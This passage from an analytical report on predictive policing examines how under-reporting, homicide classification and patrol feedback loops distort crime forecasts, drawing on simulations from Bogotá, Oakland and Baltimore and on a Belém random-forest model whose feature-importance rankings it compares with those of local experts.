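The simulation also produces little real difference between places. An average output area has about 296 crimes, so chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about 2.8 points even if every victim in Manchester were equally likely to tell the police. The observed figure is 3.3, so chance accounts for most of the spread. The real differences are probably small because simulated reporting depends on who the victim is and how deprived the area is, with effects estimated for the whole of England and Wales. The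 simulation has no term for a police station that turns people away, or for a street where residents are afraid of being seen talking to an officer. Buil-Gil and colleagues' error estimates therefore leave out such local effects, and the error in a real city would be larger.

Other simulations ignore differences in reporting between neighbourhoods. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026), which uses crime data from Baltimore, applies one reporting rate to every neighbourhood and acknowledges that separate rates would affect its results.

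### A test with unequal reporting in Bogotá

Companies that sell forecasting software reject the charge that biased arrests distort their forecasts, saying they don't use arrests. PredPol has stated that it uses neither arrests nor drug offences, and the makers of HunchLab, a rival product, have said that theirs relies on crimes reported by victims. Akpinar and colleagues tested how well this approach prevents distortion by simulating a city in which victims reported every recorded crime and police activity did not affect the data.

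They used the Bogotá survey because it gives separate victimisation and reporting rates for 19 districts. They simulated six years of crimes on a map of the city with a self-exciting model, in which each crime briefly raises the chance of others nearby. PredPol uses this type of model. They then removed crimes until each district had the number implied by its population and victimisation rate, and from those kept only the share that its residents would have reported.

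For example, the survey rates imply about 90,000 victims in the district of Usaquén and 141,000 in Kennedy over half a year. Usaquén's reporting rate was the lowest in the city, at 13%, and Kennedy's was 28%, so the police would receive about 12,000 reports from Usaquén and 40,000 from Kennedy. Kennedy would produce 3.4 times as many reports as Usaquén with 1.6 times as many victims.

Akpinar and colleagues then fitted the same kind of self-exciting model twice, once to all the crimes and once to the reported ones, using about four years of data each time. For each of the next 189 days, they used both versions to select the 50 map squares with the most predicted crime. Each square was one kilometre across, and the 50 together covered about 6% of the city. They repeated the exercise 50 times and compared the selected squares with the true hot spots, which they knew because they had generated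 the crimes.

When the model used all crimes, it predicted about the right number of hot spots in each district. When it used only reported crimes, it predicted on average 20.4% of the true number in Usaquén and 126.1% in Kennedy, or 3.3 squares too many each day. Because the list always has 50 places, each square wrongly included in Kennedy displaces a more dangerous one.

The researchers also calculated how much true crime a square needed to get on the list. With complete data, the threshold was similar in all districts that regularly had hot spots. With only reported crimes, a square in Kennedy needed 0.27 true crimes a day, while one in Rafael Uribe Uribe, where the reporting rate was 15%, needed 0.73, or 2.7 times as many. The simulation scaled the population down by a factor of 40, so only the ratio is meaningful.

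Dividing each forecast by the district's reporting rate, so that one report from Usaquén counts for about as much as two from Kennedy, corrects only part of the error. When Akpinar and colleagues tried this, districts got closer to the right number of hot spots, but often in the wrong squares. Suppose one square in Usaquén has 40 crimes and another has 30. At a 13% reporting rate, the police would hear of about five and four on average. By chance, the quieter square will produce more reports about a quarter of the time, and dividing both counts by 0.13 does not change their order. To fix this, a city would need a reporting rate for every square, and therefore a representative survey in hundreds of tiny areas.

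A simple average of each square's past crimes, weighted towards recent days, produced much the same errors as the self-exciting model. The map of past violence was hard to beat on accuracy, but it has no advantage here because both methods start from the same reports.

The size of the Bogotá effect is less certain than the mechanism. If the survey divided its roughly 10,000 respondents evenly between the 19 districts, each district had about 530, of whom about 65 had been victims. With so few victims per district, chance alone would give the districts' reporting rates a standard deviation of about 5 points, even if everyone in Bogotá were equally willing to report. The published rates have a standard deviation of 6 points. The real differences between districts may therefore be much smaller than the range from 13% to 33%, and a simulation that treats the survey rates as exact will exaggerate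 the misplacement.

Belém's model also differs from Bogotá's in what it forecasts. The simulated police in Bogotá used reported crimes to forecast reported crimes, so nothing in their data could reveal what was missing. The Belém forest uses reported crimes to forecast killings, which are much harder to overlook. If killings regularly follow months with few reported crimes in Southside, the forest can learn to forecast a higher risk from Southside's low counts, as long as the pattern of its 34 counts distinguishes it from other neighbourhoods. An analyst can check this by comparing each neighbourhood's average forecast over a year with the share of months in which a homicide followed. If the forecast is too low year after year, under-reporting is a likely cause.

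### Which killings count as homicides

This advantage depends on deaths being classified correctly. Homicide is the best-recorded violent crime, but police counts and death certificates can still give different totals.

Chagas gives figures for Pará that allow a rough check of police records against death certificates. The state's police recorded 6,735 homicides from 2020 to 2022, or 7,131 lethal violent crimes when robberies that ended in a killing and injuries that led to death are included. Chagas also reproduces counts of 2,809 homicides for 2020 and 2,847 for 2021 from the *Atlas da Violência*, a yearly Brazilian report that takes its homicide counts from death certificates. If 2022 was like 2021, the three years come to about 8,500 deaths. The police total of 7,131 is 16% lower, a gap of about 460 deaths a year. The two totals would match only if killings in Pará had fallen by almost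 half in 2022, but Belém's recorded homicides fell by 5% that year.

Chagas's 2017 rate for Belém, 64.9 lethal violent crimes per 100,000 residents, also conflicts with the homicide rate of 74.3 that Ribeiro Filho and colleagues cite, a difference of about 11 deaths a month. Homicide is the narrower category and should have the lower rate, so the two figures almost certainly come from different counting systems.

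Killings by police probably explain part of the gap in Pará. The Brazilian justice ministry's category of lethal violent crimes, which dates from 2006, covers intentional homicide, robbery ending in death, and bodily injury followed by death. Brazilian police forces usually list deaths caused by officers under a separate heading, but the death-certificate count includes them. If a police operation kills two people in a neighbourhood and nobody else is killed there that month, a table based on the ministry's category would show no homicides for that month.

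Death certificates also miss some murders. A doctor may find a bullet wound without knowing whether it came from a murder, a suicide or an accident, and will then certify a violent death of undetermined cause. Brazilian researchers call the murders among these deaths hidden homicides. They estimate the number from violent deaths whose cause is known, by calculating how often victims of the same age and sex, who died by the same means in the same kind of place, were murdered. If the share is 80% for young men shot in the street, then 50 undetermined deaths of this kind probably include about 40 murders. The method assumes that the undetermined cases resemble the others, which may be wrong if doctors leave the cause blank most often where they are afraid to name it. It also doesn't identify which deaths were murders, so it can correct a state's homicide rate but not the label of a single neighbourhood-month.

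Murder victims who disappear may be missing from both the death records and the police homicide count, because without a body there is no death certificate and the police have only a missing-person report. Those reports are one of the Belém model's 34 inputs, so the model may treat a murder with no body as a warning sign of homicide rather than as a homicide. If someone finds the body months later, the police may record the killing in a different month, or in the neighbourhood where the killers left the body.

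Legal categories leave out a smaller share of the harm. Between 2019 and 2022 Belém's police recorded 1,211 homicides, 56 robbery killings and 27 fatal injuries. If the model's label covers only homicides, it leaves out 6% of these killings. Robbery killings also followed a different trend, doubling from 7 to 14 between 2020 and 2022 while homicides fell.

These omissions change the base rate. If killings occur at a steady rate and police records omit 16% of them, a recorded base rate of 52% corresponds to a true one of about 58%. A uniform error would be tolerable, but killings by police are unlikely to be spread evenly across a city. A model that ignores them will underestimate the danger of being killed in the places where they are most frequent.

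Ribeiro Filho and colleagues note that Pará is one of nine Brazilian states with incomplete data on homicides and on how many the police solve. They suggest that their method might one day help with missing data on violent crime, but that would work only if the gaps were random. If officers in one neighbourhood routinely fail to record some killings, the random forest trained on their records would underestimate killings there, and would repeat that error when used to fill the gaps.

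### Serious harm without a death

Even a complete count of killings would leave out the violence that victims survive. In London in 2016/17, about 70 people survived a stabbing for each one who died. A label based on killings is 0 for every neighbourhood where all the victims survived.

A wounded person's survival depends on the wound and on how soon a surgeon can treat it. Suppose that in each of two neighbourhoods 40 people a year suffer a wound that would kill them without surgery. In the first, ambulances arrive quickly and 36 of the 40 survive. The second is farther from a trauma hospital, and 32 survive. The violence is the same, but the first neighbourhood has 4 killings a year and the second has 8, so the chance of at least one killing in any month is 28% in the first and 49% in the second. A forecast of killings rightly ranks the second neighbourhood higher for deaths, but the ranking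 is wrong as a guide to where people attack each other. More ambulances might do more good in the second neighbourhood than more patrols.

Much serious harm has little to do with killings. Truman and Tapp estimate that Americans suffered about 804,000 rapes and sexual assaults in 2025, nearly as many as the 907,000 aggravated assaults. Rape and sexual assault are also among the crimes that victims report least, so forecasts built on police records are weakest for these offences, and homicide labels are least informative about them.

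One response is to forecast total harm instead of killings. The Cambridge Crime Harm Index, developed by Lawrence Sherman and others at the University of Cambridge, multiplies the number of offences of each type by a weight and adds the results. The weight is the number of days in prison that English sentencing guidelines give as the starting point for an offender with no previous convictions. The table applies this method to three invented neighbourhoods, with round weights chosen for illustration.

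| | Weight (days) | Neighbourhood A | Neighbourhood B | Neighbourhood C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Murders | 5,500 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Serious woundings | 1,500 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Robberies | 350 | 4 | 8 | 2 |
| Shop thefts | 2 | 20 | 10 | 300 |
| Number of offences | | 25 | 23 | 302 |
| Harm score | | 6,940 | 10,320 | 1,300 |

B's score is 5 × 1,500 + 8 × 350 + 10 × 2 = 10,320. Police would go to C, which has a shoplifting problem, if they counted offences, and to A if they counted killings. The index ranks B first because of its five woundings.

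Weights based on sentencing guidelines reflect what judges and lawmakers consider serious, which may differ from what victims suffer, and another country's guidelines could produce a different ranking. But anyone can see and change these weights, whereas a plain count of offences implicitly gives a murder and a shop theft the same weight.

A more serious limitation is that the index still relies on recorded offences. If the police in B learn of only two of the five woundings, B's score drops to 5,820, below A's. Scores for small areas are also unstable from month to month, because one murder adds as much as about 16 robberies. Such an index is therefore more useful for ranking areas by harm over at least a year than for forecasting the next month.

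### Ambulance and hospital records

Injured people often need a doctor even if they want nothing to do with the police. Ambulance crews record where they collected a patient, and hospital staff can ask assault victims where the attack happened, a practice that hospitals in Cardiff, Wales, pioneered. Because these records don't depend on whether victims trust the police, a city can use them to check its crime counts.

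Comparing two incomplete lists can also give an estimate of how many people are on neither. Suppose that in one neighbourhood the police know of 60 people wounded in assaults over a year, the hospital treated 50, and 30 are on both lists. The police know of 30 of the hospital's 50 patients, or 60%. If they also know of 60% of all the wounded, the total number wounded is 60 / 0.6 = 100. The two lists together contain 60 + 50 − 30 = 80 people, so about 20 are on neither.

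This estimate works only if being on one list doesn't change a person's chance of being on the other. Severe wounds tend to bring both an ambulance and a patrol car, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. People hiding from a gang or the immigration authorities may avoid both services, which also makes the estimate too low.

Even so, the comparison provides a reporting rate without a new survey, an option the Bogotá researchers lacked. If the police know of 60% of the hospital's assault patients from Northside and 30% of those from Southside, the city has good reason not to take Southside's low counts at face value. With 50 patients from each neighbourhood, the margin of error is about 14 percentage points for Northside and 13 for Southside, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. For areas as small as London's, the hospital would have too few patients to estimate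 a separate rate for each.

Health records also have gaps, since they omit threats and robberies in which nobody is hurt. An assault victim may tell the nurse that he fell, and a busy receptionist may leave the location blank or write only "street". People who live far from a hospital, or who can't afford treatment, are less likely to go with a minor wound, so attendance also varies between neighbourhoods. Finding out which victims appear in both hospital and police records requires comparing names. If patients learn that the hospital shares their names with the police, some will stop coming. A city can avoid this by sharing only the place and date of each assault, but it then has to guess which hospital cases match which police reports.

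## Can police activity make the forecast confirm itself?

A feedback loop begins when police send extra officers to a neighbourhood because of a forecast. The crimes those officers discover raise the neighbourhood's recorded count, and with it the next forecast. The higher count then seems to confirm the first forecast, even if the neighbourhood is no more dangerous than before.

This loop can start even when the records are unbiased. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for simulating the long-term effects of machine-learning systems, includes it as a test case and notes that a brief rise in crime or one inaccurate forecast can set it off. How strong the loop becomes depends mainly on how much of the data comes from crimes that officers discover themselves.

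### One officer and two areas

Ensign and colleagues modelled the loop with one officer, two areas and an urn of coloured balls. The urn holds a red ball for each past crime record from area A and a black ball for each one from area B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the matching area. If the officer discovers a crime there, another ball of the same colour goes into the urn. The share of red balls is therefore both the department's estimate of A's share of crime and the chance that the officer goes to A. Ideally, each area's share of patrols would match its share of crime.

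Suppose an officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to each area. The patrols should then be split evenly, but the urn has no tendency to move towards an even split. The long-run share of patrols going to A is a random draw from a beta distribution whose parameters are the starting numbers of red and black balls. With ten records from each area at the start, that share could settle almost anywhere between 30% and 70%. With hundreds of records, it will stay close to its starting value, even if the old records were inaccurate. If officers instead chose the area by tossing a coin, they would eventually learn that the two areas have equal rates.

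Suppose the officer discovers a crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B. The table, called a replacement matrix, shows the average number of balls the officer adds per visit.

| | Red balls added (A) | Black balls added (B) |
|---|---|---|
| Officer visits A | 0.10 | 0 |
| Officer visits B | 0 | 0.11 |

The loop arises because an area without an officer produces no records. If patrols are split evenly, B supplies 0.11 of every 0.21 new records, or 52.4%. If B then gets 52.4% of patrols, it supplies 54.8% of new records. B's share of new records is always higher than its share of patrols, so its patrol share keeps rising until it reaches 100%. Ensign and colleagues proved that this is certain to happen in the long run, although the correct share for B is 52.4%.

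The long-run result can take an extremely long time to appear. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and the officer makes one visit a day, B's share on the average path reaches 60% after about 1,440 balls, or 37 years. It reaches 90% only after about 350 billion balls. When two areas are this similar, chance in the early years will affect the split much more than the one-point difference in crime. The proof is good reason to distrust such a system's estimates, but it does not show that a city will soon send every patrol to one place.

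### How reports from residents weaken the loop

Residents report crimes whether or not an officer is nearby. Ensign and colleagues added these reports to the model by giving discovered and reported incidents weights w_d and w_r, which add up to 1. Officers discover crime at rates d_A and d_B, and residents report it at rates r_A and r_B.

| | Records added for A | Records added for B |
|---|---|---|
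| Officer visits A | w_d × d_A + w_r × r_A | w_r × r_B |
| Officer visits B | w_r × r_A | w_d × d_B + w_r × r_B |

Neither area now has a zero, because reports arrive from both every day. If the weights are equal and the rates are again 10% and 11%, a visit to A adds 0.10 records for A and 0.055 for B on average, while a visit to B adds 0.05 for A and 0.11 for B. The patrol share settles where it equals the share of new records. For A, that share is the value of x that solves

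0.005x² − 0.11x + 0.05 = 0,

which is 46.4%. B therefore gets 53.6% of patrols, close to the correct 52.4%.

The next table gives the long-run result for other weights, and for a second pair of areas with rates of 10% and 20%.

| Weight on discovered incidents | Patrols to B, rates of 10% and 11% | Patrols to B, rates of 10% and 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% (correct share) | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| 5% | 52.4% | 67.1% |
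| 50% | 53.6% | 73.2% |
| 90% | 62.4% | 91.1% |
| 99% | 91.0% | 99.0% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% |

Incidents reported by the public weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it, because officers still discover incidents only in the areas they visit. Ensign and colleagues point out that the error is small when the two areas have similar crime rates, but a forecast is of little use in that case because it would barely change where officers go.

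The 5% row is probably the most realistic for crimes with a victim, because in the survey for England and Wales, officers discovered fewer than one in twenty of the crimes known to police. The loop would hardly affect a forecast of burglary but could badly distort a forecast of drug dealing.

The model also assumes that residents of both areas report crime at the true rate. The Bogotá survey suggests they may not. If they don't, a forecast that gives no weight to incidents discovered by police would settle on the wrong share even without a feedback loop.

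### Simulating drug patrols in Oakland

Both of the best-known simulations of the loop use drug crime in Oakland, California. In *To predict and serve*, Lum and Isaac (2016) estimated drug use without police data. They created an artificial population that matched the city's residents and used a national health survey to estimate how many people in each grid square used illegal drugs. Estimated use was fairly even across the city, but police records for 2010 showed about 200 times as many drug arrests in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

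They then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents for drug policing at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups. In this part of the simulation, the algorithm's predictions did not affect later records, so the result shows only that the algorithm reproduced the pattern already in them.

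To simulate feedback, Lum and Isaac increased the number of crimes observed by 20% wherever the algorithm sent officers, and fed the extra crimes into the following days' forecasts. The gap between the predicted crime rates of targeted and other squares grew wider than it did without the extra crimes. The 20% is an assumption, so the simulation shows what would follow if patrols found more crime, but not how much more they find. In the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, they add that this result doesn't depend on their estimates of drug use, and that even records that were representative at the start would become unrepresentative.

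Ensign and colleagues tested their urn on the same Oakland data, using the two areas with the most police records, which had 609 and 379. Estimated drug incidents were much closer, at 3.69 and 2.82 a day, so the first area should have received 56.7% of patrols. They ran the urn 1,000 times for 1,000 days each. Each ball had a 1% chance of being removed each day, to imitate software that uses only recent data. When only discovered incidents added balls to the urn, it converged to sending 100% of patrols to the first area.

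The loop runs much faster when old records fade, because old records slow any change in the split. On the average path, the first area's share rises from 62% to about 94% in 1,000 days if old records fade at this rate, but only to about 70% if they never fade.

When discovered and reported incidents had equal weight, the urn came closer to the correct share of 56.7% but did not reach it; the formula behind the earlier table gives about 60%. Ensign and colleagues also ran the PredPol algorithm, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Its patrol shares varied widely between runs and neither converged neatly to 100% nor settled at the correct value, so the 100% figure describes the urn better than the software.

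PredPol's makers say they don't use drug offences, which partly answers these simulations. The Markup (2021), a US news organisation that investigated the software, also notes that Lum and Isaac's study used no forecasts that a police department had received.

### Discarding records in proportion to patrol

Ensign and colleagues propose a correction that filters the data going into the software without changing the software itself. The department would discard a larger share of the incidents discovered in areas that police were more likely to visit.

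For example, suppose that crime is equally common in A and B, and that the officer visits A on 90 days out of 100 and B on the other 10, discovering a crime on 10% of visits to each. On average, the officer finds nine crimes in A and one in B. If the department discards each record from A with 90% probability and each record from B with 10% probability, it keeps an average of 0.9 records from each, so recorded crime is equal in the two areas. The urn model achieves the same effect if the officer draws a second ball after discovering a crime and adds a new ball only if the second is the other colour.

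Reported incidents don't depend on where the officer went, so they need no such filter, and the corrected urn counts them in full for the area without a patrol. In the Oakland simulations, the corrected urn converged to the right share, both with discovered incidents alone and with reports added. PredPol's forecasts then fluctuated around the right share but remained noisy.

Part of the noise comes from the correction. In the example, the department keeps fewer than two of its ten records. It could instead keep all ten and divide each by the chance of a visit, as survey statisticians do when some people are more likely than others to be in the sample. The nine records from A would count as 10, and so would the single record from B. But if the officer happened to find two crimes in B one month, B would look twice as dangerous as A.

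The correction also depends on several assumptions:

- **Equal effort on every visit.** If officers search harder in areas that a forecast has flagged, they find more per visit. Suppose they find twice as much in A for this reason. The corrected urn would then send two-thirds of patrols to A, although crime is equal.
- **A known chance of visiting each area.** The department needs to record where officers went, and some areas can't have a zero chance of a visit, because no weighting can recover crimes from a place that police never enter.
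- **Reports that match crime.** If residents of one area report less, the correction leaves that error in place. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their solution may not work without this assumption.
- **Crime that patrols don't change.** The rates of 10% and 11% stay the same however many officers are present.

### Do simple maps avoid the loop?

Maps of past violence use the same police records as the models. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* tested whether maps are also subject to the feedback loop. It simulated 300 days of patrols in Baltimore from January 2019, using real crime records and three methods of choosing where to send officers: PredPol's algorithm, a smoothed map of the past month's crime, and a smoothed map that started with a year of crime data. The researchers ran each method under eight settings, which varied the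 number of officers, the type of crime and whether residents' reports were included.

All three methods showed feedback. PredPol was the most accurate on average in seven of the eight settings, and it usually spread patrols most evenly. But its distribution of patrols across neighbourhoods became more unequal over time in all eight settings, compared with six for the one-month map and three for the longer-memory map. By the last day, the longer-memory map was the most accurate in six settings. These results fit the Oakland calculation, in which forgetting old records speeds up the feedback.

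The direction of the bias also varied. When the researchers used only aggravated assaults, PredPol's patrols shifted towards Black neighbourhoods, and when they used all crimes, the patrols shifted towards White neighbourhoods in most settings. Unlike in the urn, the bias did not grow steadily. When reports rose somewhere new, patrols moved there and the inequality fell for a while. A city therefore can't assume that Oakland's result will hold for its own records.

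These simulations probably exaggerate how quickly the loop works. They assume that one officer in a neighbourhood has a 50% chance of detecting each crime there, and that three officers together detect 87.5% of crimes. Real officers discover only a small part of the crime that victims suffer. The simulations also assume that patrols do not prevent any crime, but prevention would weaken the loop or reverse it.

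Limited police numbers can create hot spots even when the records are unbiased. *A Comparative Simulation Study* describes an earlier experiment that ran PredPol's algorithm on invented crimes scattered at random. Hot spots formed within 48 days of simulated patrols, but not when the experimenters removed the feedback. Because police could go to only ten areas, it is unclear whether the algorithm or the shortage of officers caused the hot spots. An analyst who always sent officers to the top ten places on a hand-drawn map might produce the same result.

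### Evidence from a deployed system

Independent studies of deployed systems are rare, partly because, according to The Markup, the companies have not released their raw data. *Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) draws on data obtained from a US jurisdiction of more than a million people where police used PredPol. For each shift, the software divided the area into boxes 500 feet square and marked the 24 boxes with the highest predicted risk in each district. Officers were supposed to visit these boxes between calls.

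In November 2019 the department added residential and commercial burglary to the crimes used in the forecast. This changed which boxes were marked on officers' maps, but the software kept calculating which boxes the old list would have marked. Jabri could therefore compare boxes that officers had been told to visit with boxes that only the old list would have marked, adjusting for recent crime in each.

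Calls about shots fired rose by 0.51 to 0.58 for every 1,000 marked boxes per shift, about as much as the average of 0.49 in such boxes. The forecast used these calls as an input, so sending officers to a box produced records that would tend to send them back there. Jabri suggests that residents may have been more willing to call when officers were nearby, or that officers heard the shots themselves. Either could have happened without any change in the number of shootings.

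Serious property and violent crimes fell by about 3 for every 1,000 marked boxes per shift, or nearly 30%. Most of these crimes were also inputs to the forecast. This drop was at least five times as large as the rise in shots-fired calls, so the number of records from a marked box probably fell overall, which would make the software less likely to mark it again. Jabri concludes that whether the feedback makes a box more or less likely to be marked again depends on which crimes go into the forecast.

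This study is the best field evidence here, but it measured only how patrols changed the records, not how those records changed later forecasts. The jurisdiction didn't record where its patrol cars went, so Jabri could not confirm how long officers spent in each box. For the same reason, the department could not have applied Ensign and colleagues' correction, which also requires officers to visit boxes with known probabilities rather than follow a fixed rule of patrolling the top 24.

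Other evidence is less direct. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018) found that arrests in Los Angeles were higher at predicted places, but lower or unchanged after adjusting for the amount of crime there. *Negotiating Risk Boundaries in AI for Policing Through Mixed-Stakeholder Deliberation* (2026), a British study, lists feedback loops among the risks of hot spot forecasting. Its example of such a forecast is a West Midlands Police model for knife crime, but it supports the warning with Ensign and colleagues' work, which does not concern that model.

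### How far the loop reaches a homicide forecast

In the urn model, police discoveries are both the input and the outcome being predicted. The Belém random forest differs because it predicts homicides, which police rarely discover only because they happened to be on patrol.

The crime counts used as inputs are more sensitive to police activity than the homicide count being forecast. Ribeiro and colleagues include drug trafficking, "reception" (receiving stolen goods), and the Brazilian offences of contempt (insulting a public official) and disobedience (refusing an official's lawful order). Counts of contempt and disobedience depend heavily on how often residents encounter officers, and police find most trafficking and many stolen goods through searches. All four counts can therefore rise with police activity while violence stays the same.

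The following example uses invented numbers. Two neighbourhoods, Harbour and Hill, each have a 45% chance of a homicide every month, and police normally record 10 incidents a month in each across the four offences. The model raises its forecast odds of a homicide by 5% for each extra record, because in the past violent neighbourhoods also had more drug dealing. The city flags any neighbourhood with a forecast above 50% and moves officers there from other places.

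| | Police-dependent records in Hill | Forecast for Hill | Police-dependent records in Harbour | Forecast for Harbour | True chance in both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 1 | 15 | 51% | 10 | 45% | 45% |
| Month 2 | 20 | 57% | 8 | 43% | 45% |
| Month 3 | 30 | 68% | 5 | 39% | 45% |

In month 1, Hill happens to have five more records than usual, which is enough for a flag. The extra officers sent there make more arrests, which raises the forecast. By month 3 the model puts Hill 29 points above Harbour, although violence has not changed in either place. The model has not been retrained, so it applies the same rule even though the counts no longer relate to violence as they did in the training data.

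A random forest would limit this effect, because its forecast stops rising once the four counts have passed all the trees' cut-offs. The other 30 counts in the Belém table would also limit the rise if they did not change.

Retraining on homicides then corrects part of the error. Suppose the original data contained 20 months with about 30 police-dependent records each, and a homicide followed 14 of those months, or 70%. After a year of heavy patrols, Hill adds 12 more such months, and a homicide follows about five of them. The forecast for such months falls to 19 out of 32, or 59%. After another year it falls to 55%, which is still too high for Hill.

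Because the label is homicide, retraining moves the forecast towards the true risk. If the label had been recorded crime of any kind, retraining would have confirmed the error, because Hill would have had far more recorded crime than Harbour. However, the model now also forecasts 59% for the neighbourhoods that the original 20 months came from, where the risk really was 70%, unless their other counts distinguish them from Hill.

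Police activity can still affect the label through a few killings. If a city's homicide count included people killed by police, aggressive operations in flagged neighbourhoods could produce the deaths the model had forecast. Police can more easily influence labels that combine homicide with aggravated assault, such as Newark's, because officers have some discretion over how to classify a fight.

An analyst could test how much the forecast depends on police activity by training a second forest without the four offences. If it scored almost as well on later months, the city could drop these counts. If it scored much worse, the city would have to decide whether the better forecast was worth the distortion, and would at least need to record patrol hours to detect the distortion.

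### When prevention makes a correct forecast look wrong

Patrols can also reduce the violence that a model has forecast. Chalfin, Hansen and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Police Force Size and Civilian Race* that each additional officer in US cities prevents about 0.1 homicides. Jabri reports that the same work also found that larger forces record more low-level offences, such as drug possession and disorderly conduct. Extra officers could therefore raise the inputs to a homicide model while reducing the number of homicides.

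If the American estimate applied to Hill, ten extra officers for a year would prevent about one killing. A 45% monthly chance of a homicide corresponds to about seven killings a year, so preventing one would lower the true chance to about 40%, while the forecast in the invented example rose to 68%. The prevented killing would make the forecast look slightly worse. An analyst could not see the difference in one neighbourhood's data, because Hill would have a homicide in about 4.8 months of the year instead of 5.4.

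A stronger effect on homicides would cause a different problem when the city retrained the model. Suppose a neighbourhood has a 60% chance of a homicide with ordinary policing, and an intensive programme of patrols and outreach lowers it to 40%. In the new training data, killings follow high counts of threats and robberies less often. The retrained model forecasts 40%, which is below the cut-off, so the city ends the programme. The risk returns to 60%, and after the next retraining the model flags the neighbourhood again. The model accurately describes what happened under the last policy, but the city needs to know what would happen without the programme.

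A department can also excuse any false alarm by saying that its patrols prevented the crime. In Plainfield, New Jersey, The Markup compared the software's forecasts with reported crimes and concluded that it was very bad at predicting them. The Markup's *Predictive Policing Software Terrible at Predicting Crimes* (2023) reports that officials said they had never used the software to direct patrols and that any visits to predicted locations were coincidental. If so, patrols guided by the forecasts could not have prevented the missing crimes, and the forecasts could not have started a feedback loop.

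An analyst can sometimes adjust for prevention. Police officers in England and Wales have to predict which domestic abuse cases will lead to serious further abuse, and an officer who expects it may act to prevent it. Grogger, Jordan and Kirchmaier developed methods to adjust for this in *Explaining the Predictive Performance of Police in Cases of Domestic Abuse* (2026). Even after the adjustment, the officers' predictions were poor, and in some cases worse than chance, so prevention did not account for the errors.

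A more reliable method is to compare flagged places with and without extra patrols. *Policing Chronic and Temporary Hot Spots of Violent Crime* (2020) describes a year-long field trial in Pittsburgh that did this within the same places. Places with long-term violence could receive extra patrols at most half of the time, and places with a temporary rise at most 15% of the time. The remaining weeks show what happens at a predicted hot spot under ordinary policing.

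The same weeks would also be useful for retraining, because a model trained only on periods of ordinary policing would avoid most of the distortion from extra drug arrests and prevented killings. However, the city would lose up to half of its data from the most violent places, and some distortion would remain if a patrol's effects lasted beyond the week in which it took place.

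## Can the model show why killings happen?

A random forest gives a forecast but no reason for it. Ribeiro and colleagues considered this a loss because they wanted to learn which crimes were directly related to particular homicides, and they thought one crime may influence another. Their next step was to try explanation methods, which are programs that probe a finished model from outside. These methods usually produce a feature ranking, which orders the model's inputs by how much its output or accuracy depends on each one. The ranking describes the model, so explaining why people in Belém kill each other takes other evidence.

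### How a ranking is made

The simplest method shuffles one column of the table. scikit-learn's *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the manual of a popular machine-learning library, describes the steps. An analyst scores the model on test rows, then shuffles one input so that each row gets another row's value, and scores the model again without retraining it. She repeats the shuffle K times. The input's importance is

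s − (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K,

where s is the original score and s₁ to s_K are the scores after each shuffle. The table applies this to the Belém forest, which was right in 457 of 602 test rows. The shuffled results are invented.

| Column shuffled | Rows right after three shuffles | Average | Loss of accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 457 | |
| Threats | 424, 430, 427 | 427 | 5.0 points |
| Noise complaints | 455, 458, 455 | 456 | 0.2 points |

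Threats would rank above noise complaints because removing them reduces this forest's accuracy more. Another model fitted to the same table might rely on different inputs.

Overlapping inputs can make importance rankings misleading. Belém's table has separate columns for bodily injury, fights and physical aggression, which probably rise and fall together. If an analyst shuffles one, the forest can still use the other two, so all three may look unimportant. The scikit-learn page gives an example using breast cancer data, where every input to the forest seems unimportant for this reason. Shuffling can also create impossible rows, such as a month with 60 threats and almost no other crime. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, argue that this makes the rankings flawed, because the model must make predictions for cases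 unlike any it was trained on.

Other methods measure different things. Lofo removes an input, retrains the model and records the change in its score. SHAP, one of the most popular methods, divides credit for a forecast among the inputs, using a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. Suppose a forecast would be 50% with no information, 65% given only a neighbourhood's threats, 60% given only its robberies and 70% given both. Threats add 15 points if they are added first and 10 if they are added second, so their share is the average, 12.5 points. Robberies add 10 or 5, so their share is 7.5. Together, the shares equal the 20-point rise from 50% to 70%. Averaging the size of each input's share over many rows gives a ranking of the inputs.

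### Six methods and six experts

Ribeiro Filho and colleagues applied six such methods to the Belém model, and each method ranked all 35 inputs. At their request, the state's public security body nominated six experts (two military police officers, two managers and two specialists in statistics). Each expert ranked the ten inputs they considered most related to homicide.

The table shows how each method ranked some of the inputs. A dash means the input was outside that method's top ten. The English papers call the "Robbery" column "assault".

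| Input | SHAP | Eli5 | Dalex | CIU | Skater | Lofo | Experts who chose it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threats | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Robbery | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | – | 5 of 6 |
| Bodily injury | 2 | 2 | 3 | – | 3 | – | 5 of 6 |
| Homicide | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 | 5 | – | 6 of 6 |
| Drug trafficking | 9 | – | 5 | 5 | – | 10 | 5 of 6 |
| Traffic damage | 8 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 7 | – | None |
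| Abandonment of the home | 6 | 10 | 7 | – | 9 | 3 | None |
| Attempted murder | – | – | – | – | – | 2 | 6 of 6 |
| Rape | – | – | – | – | – | – | 5 of 6 |

When the researchers combined all 12 lists, giving ten points for a first place and one for a tenth, threats came first with 80 points. Robbery had 76, homicide 67 and bodily injury 60.

They compared the lists using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two lists have the same order, 0 if the orders are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. No pair of methods scored above 0.4, and Eli5 and Lofo scored −0.4. Ribeiro Filho and colleagues conclude that the model is difficult to explain. That seems too pessimistic about the top of the lists, where five of the six methods put threats first and robbery second or third. The methods probably disagree mostly further down, where removing any one input makes little difference and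 chance differences decide the order. Lofo is the exception, perhaps because a retrained forest can use other counts in place of the missing threats.

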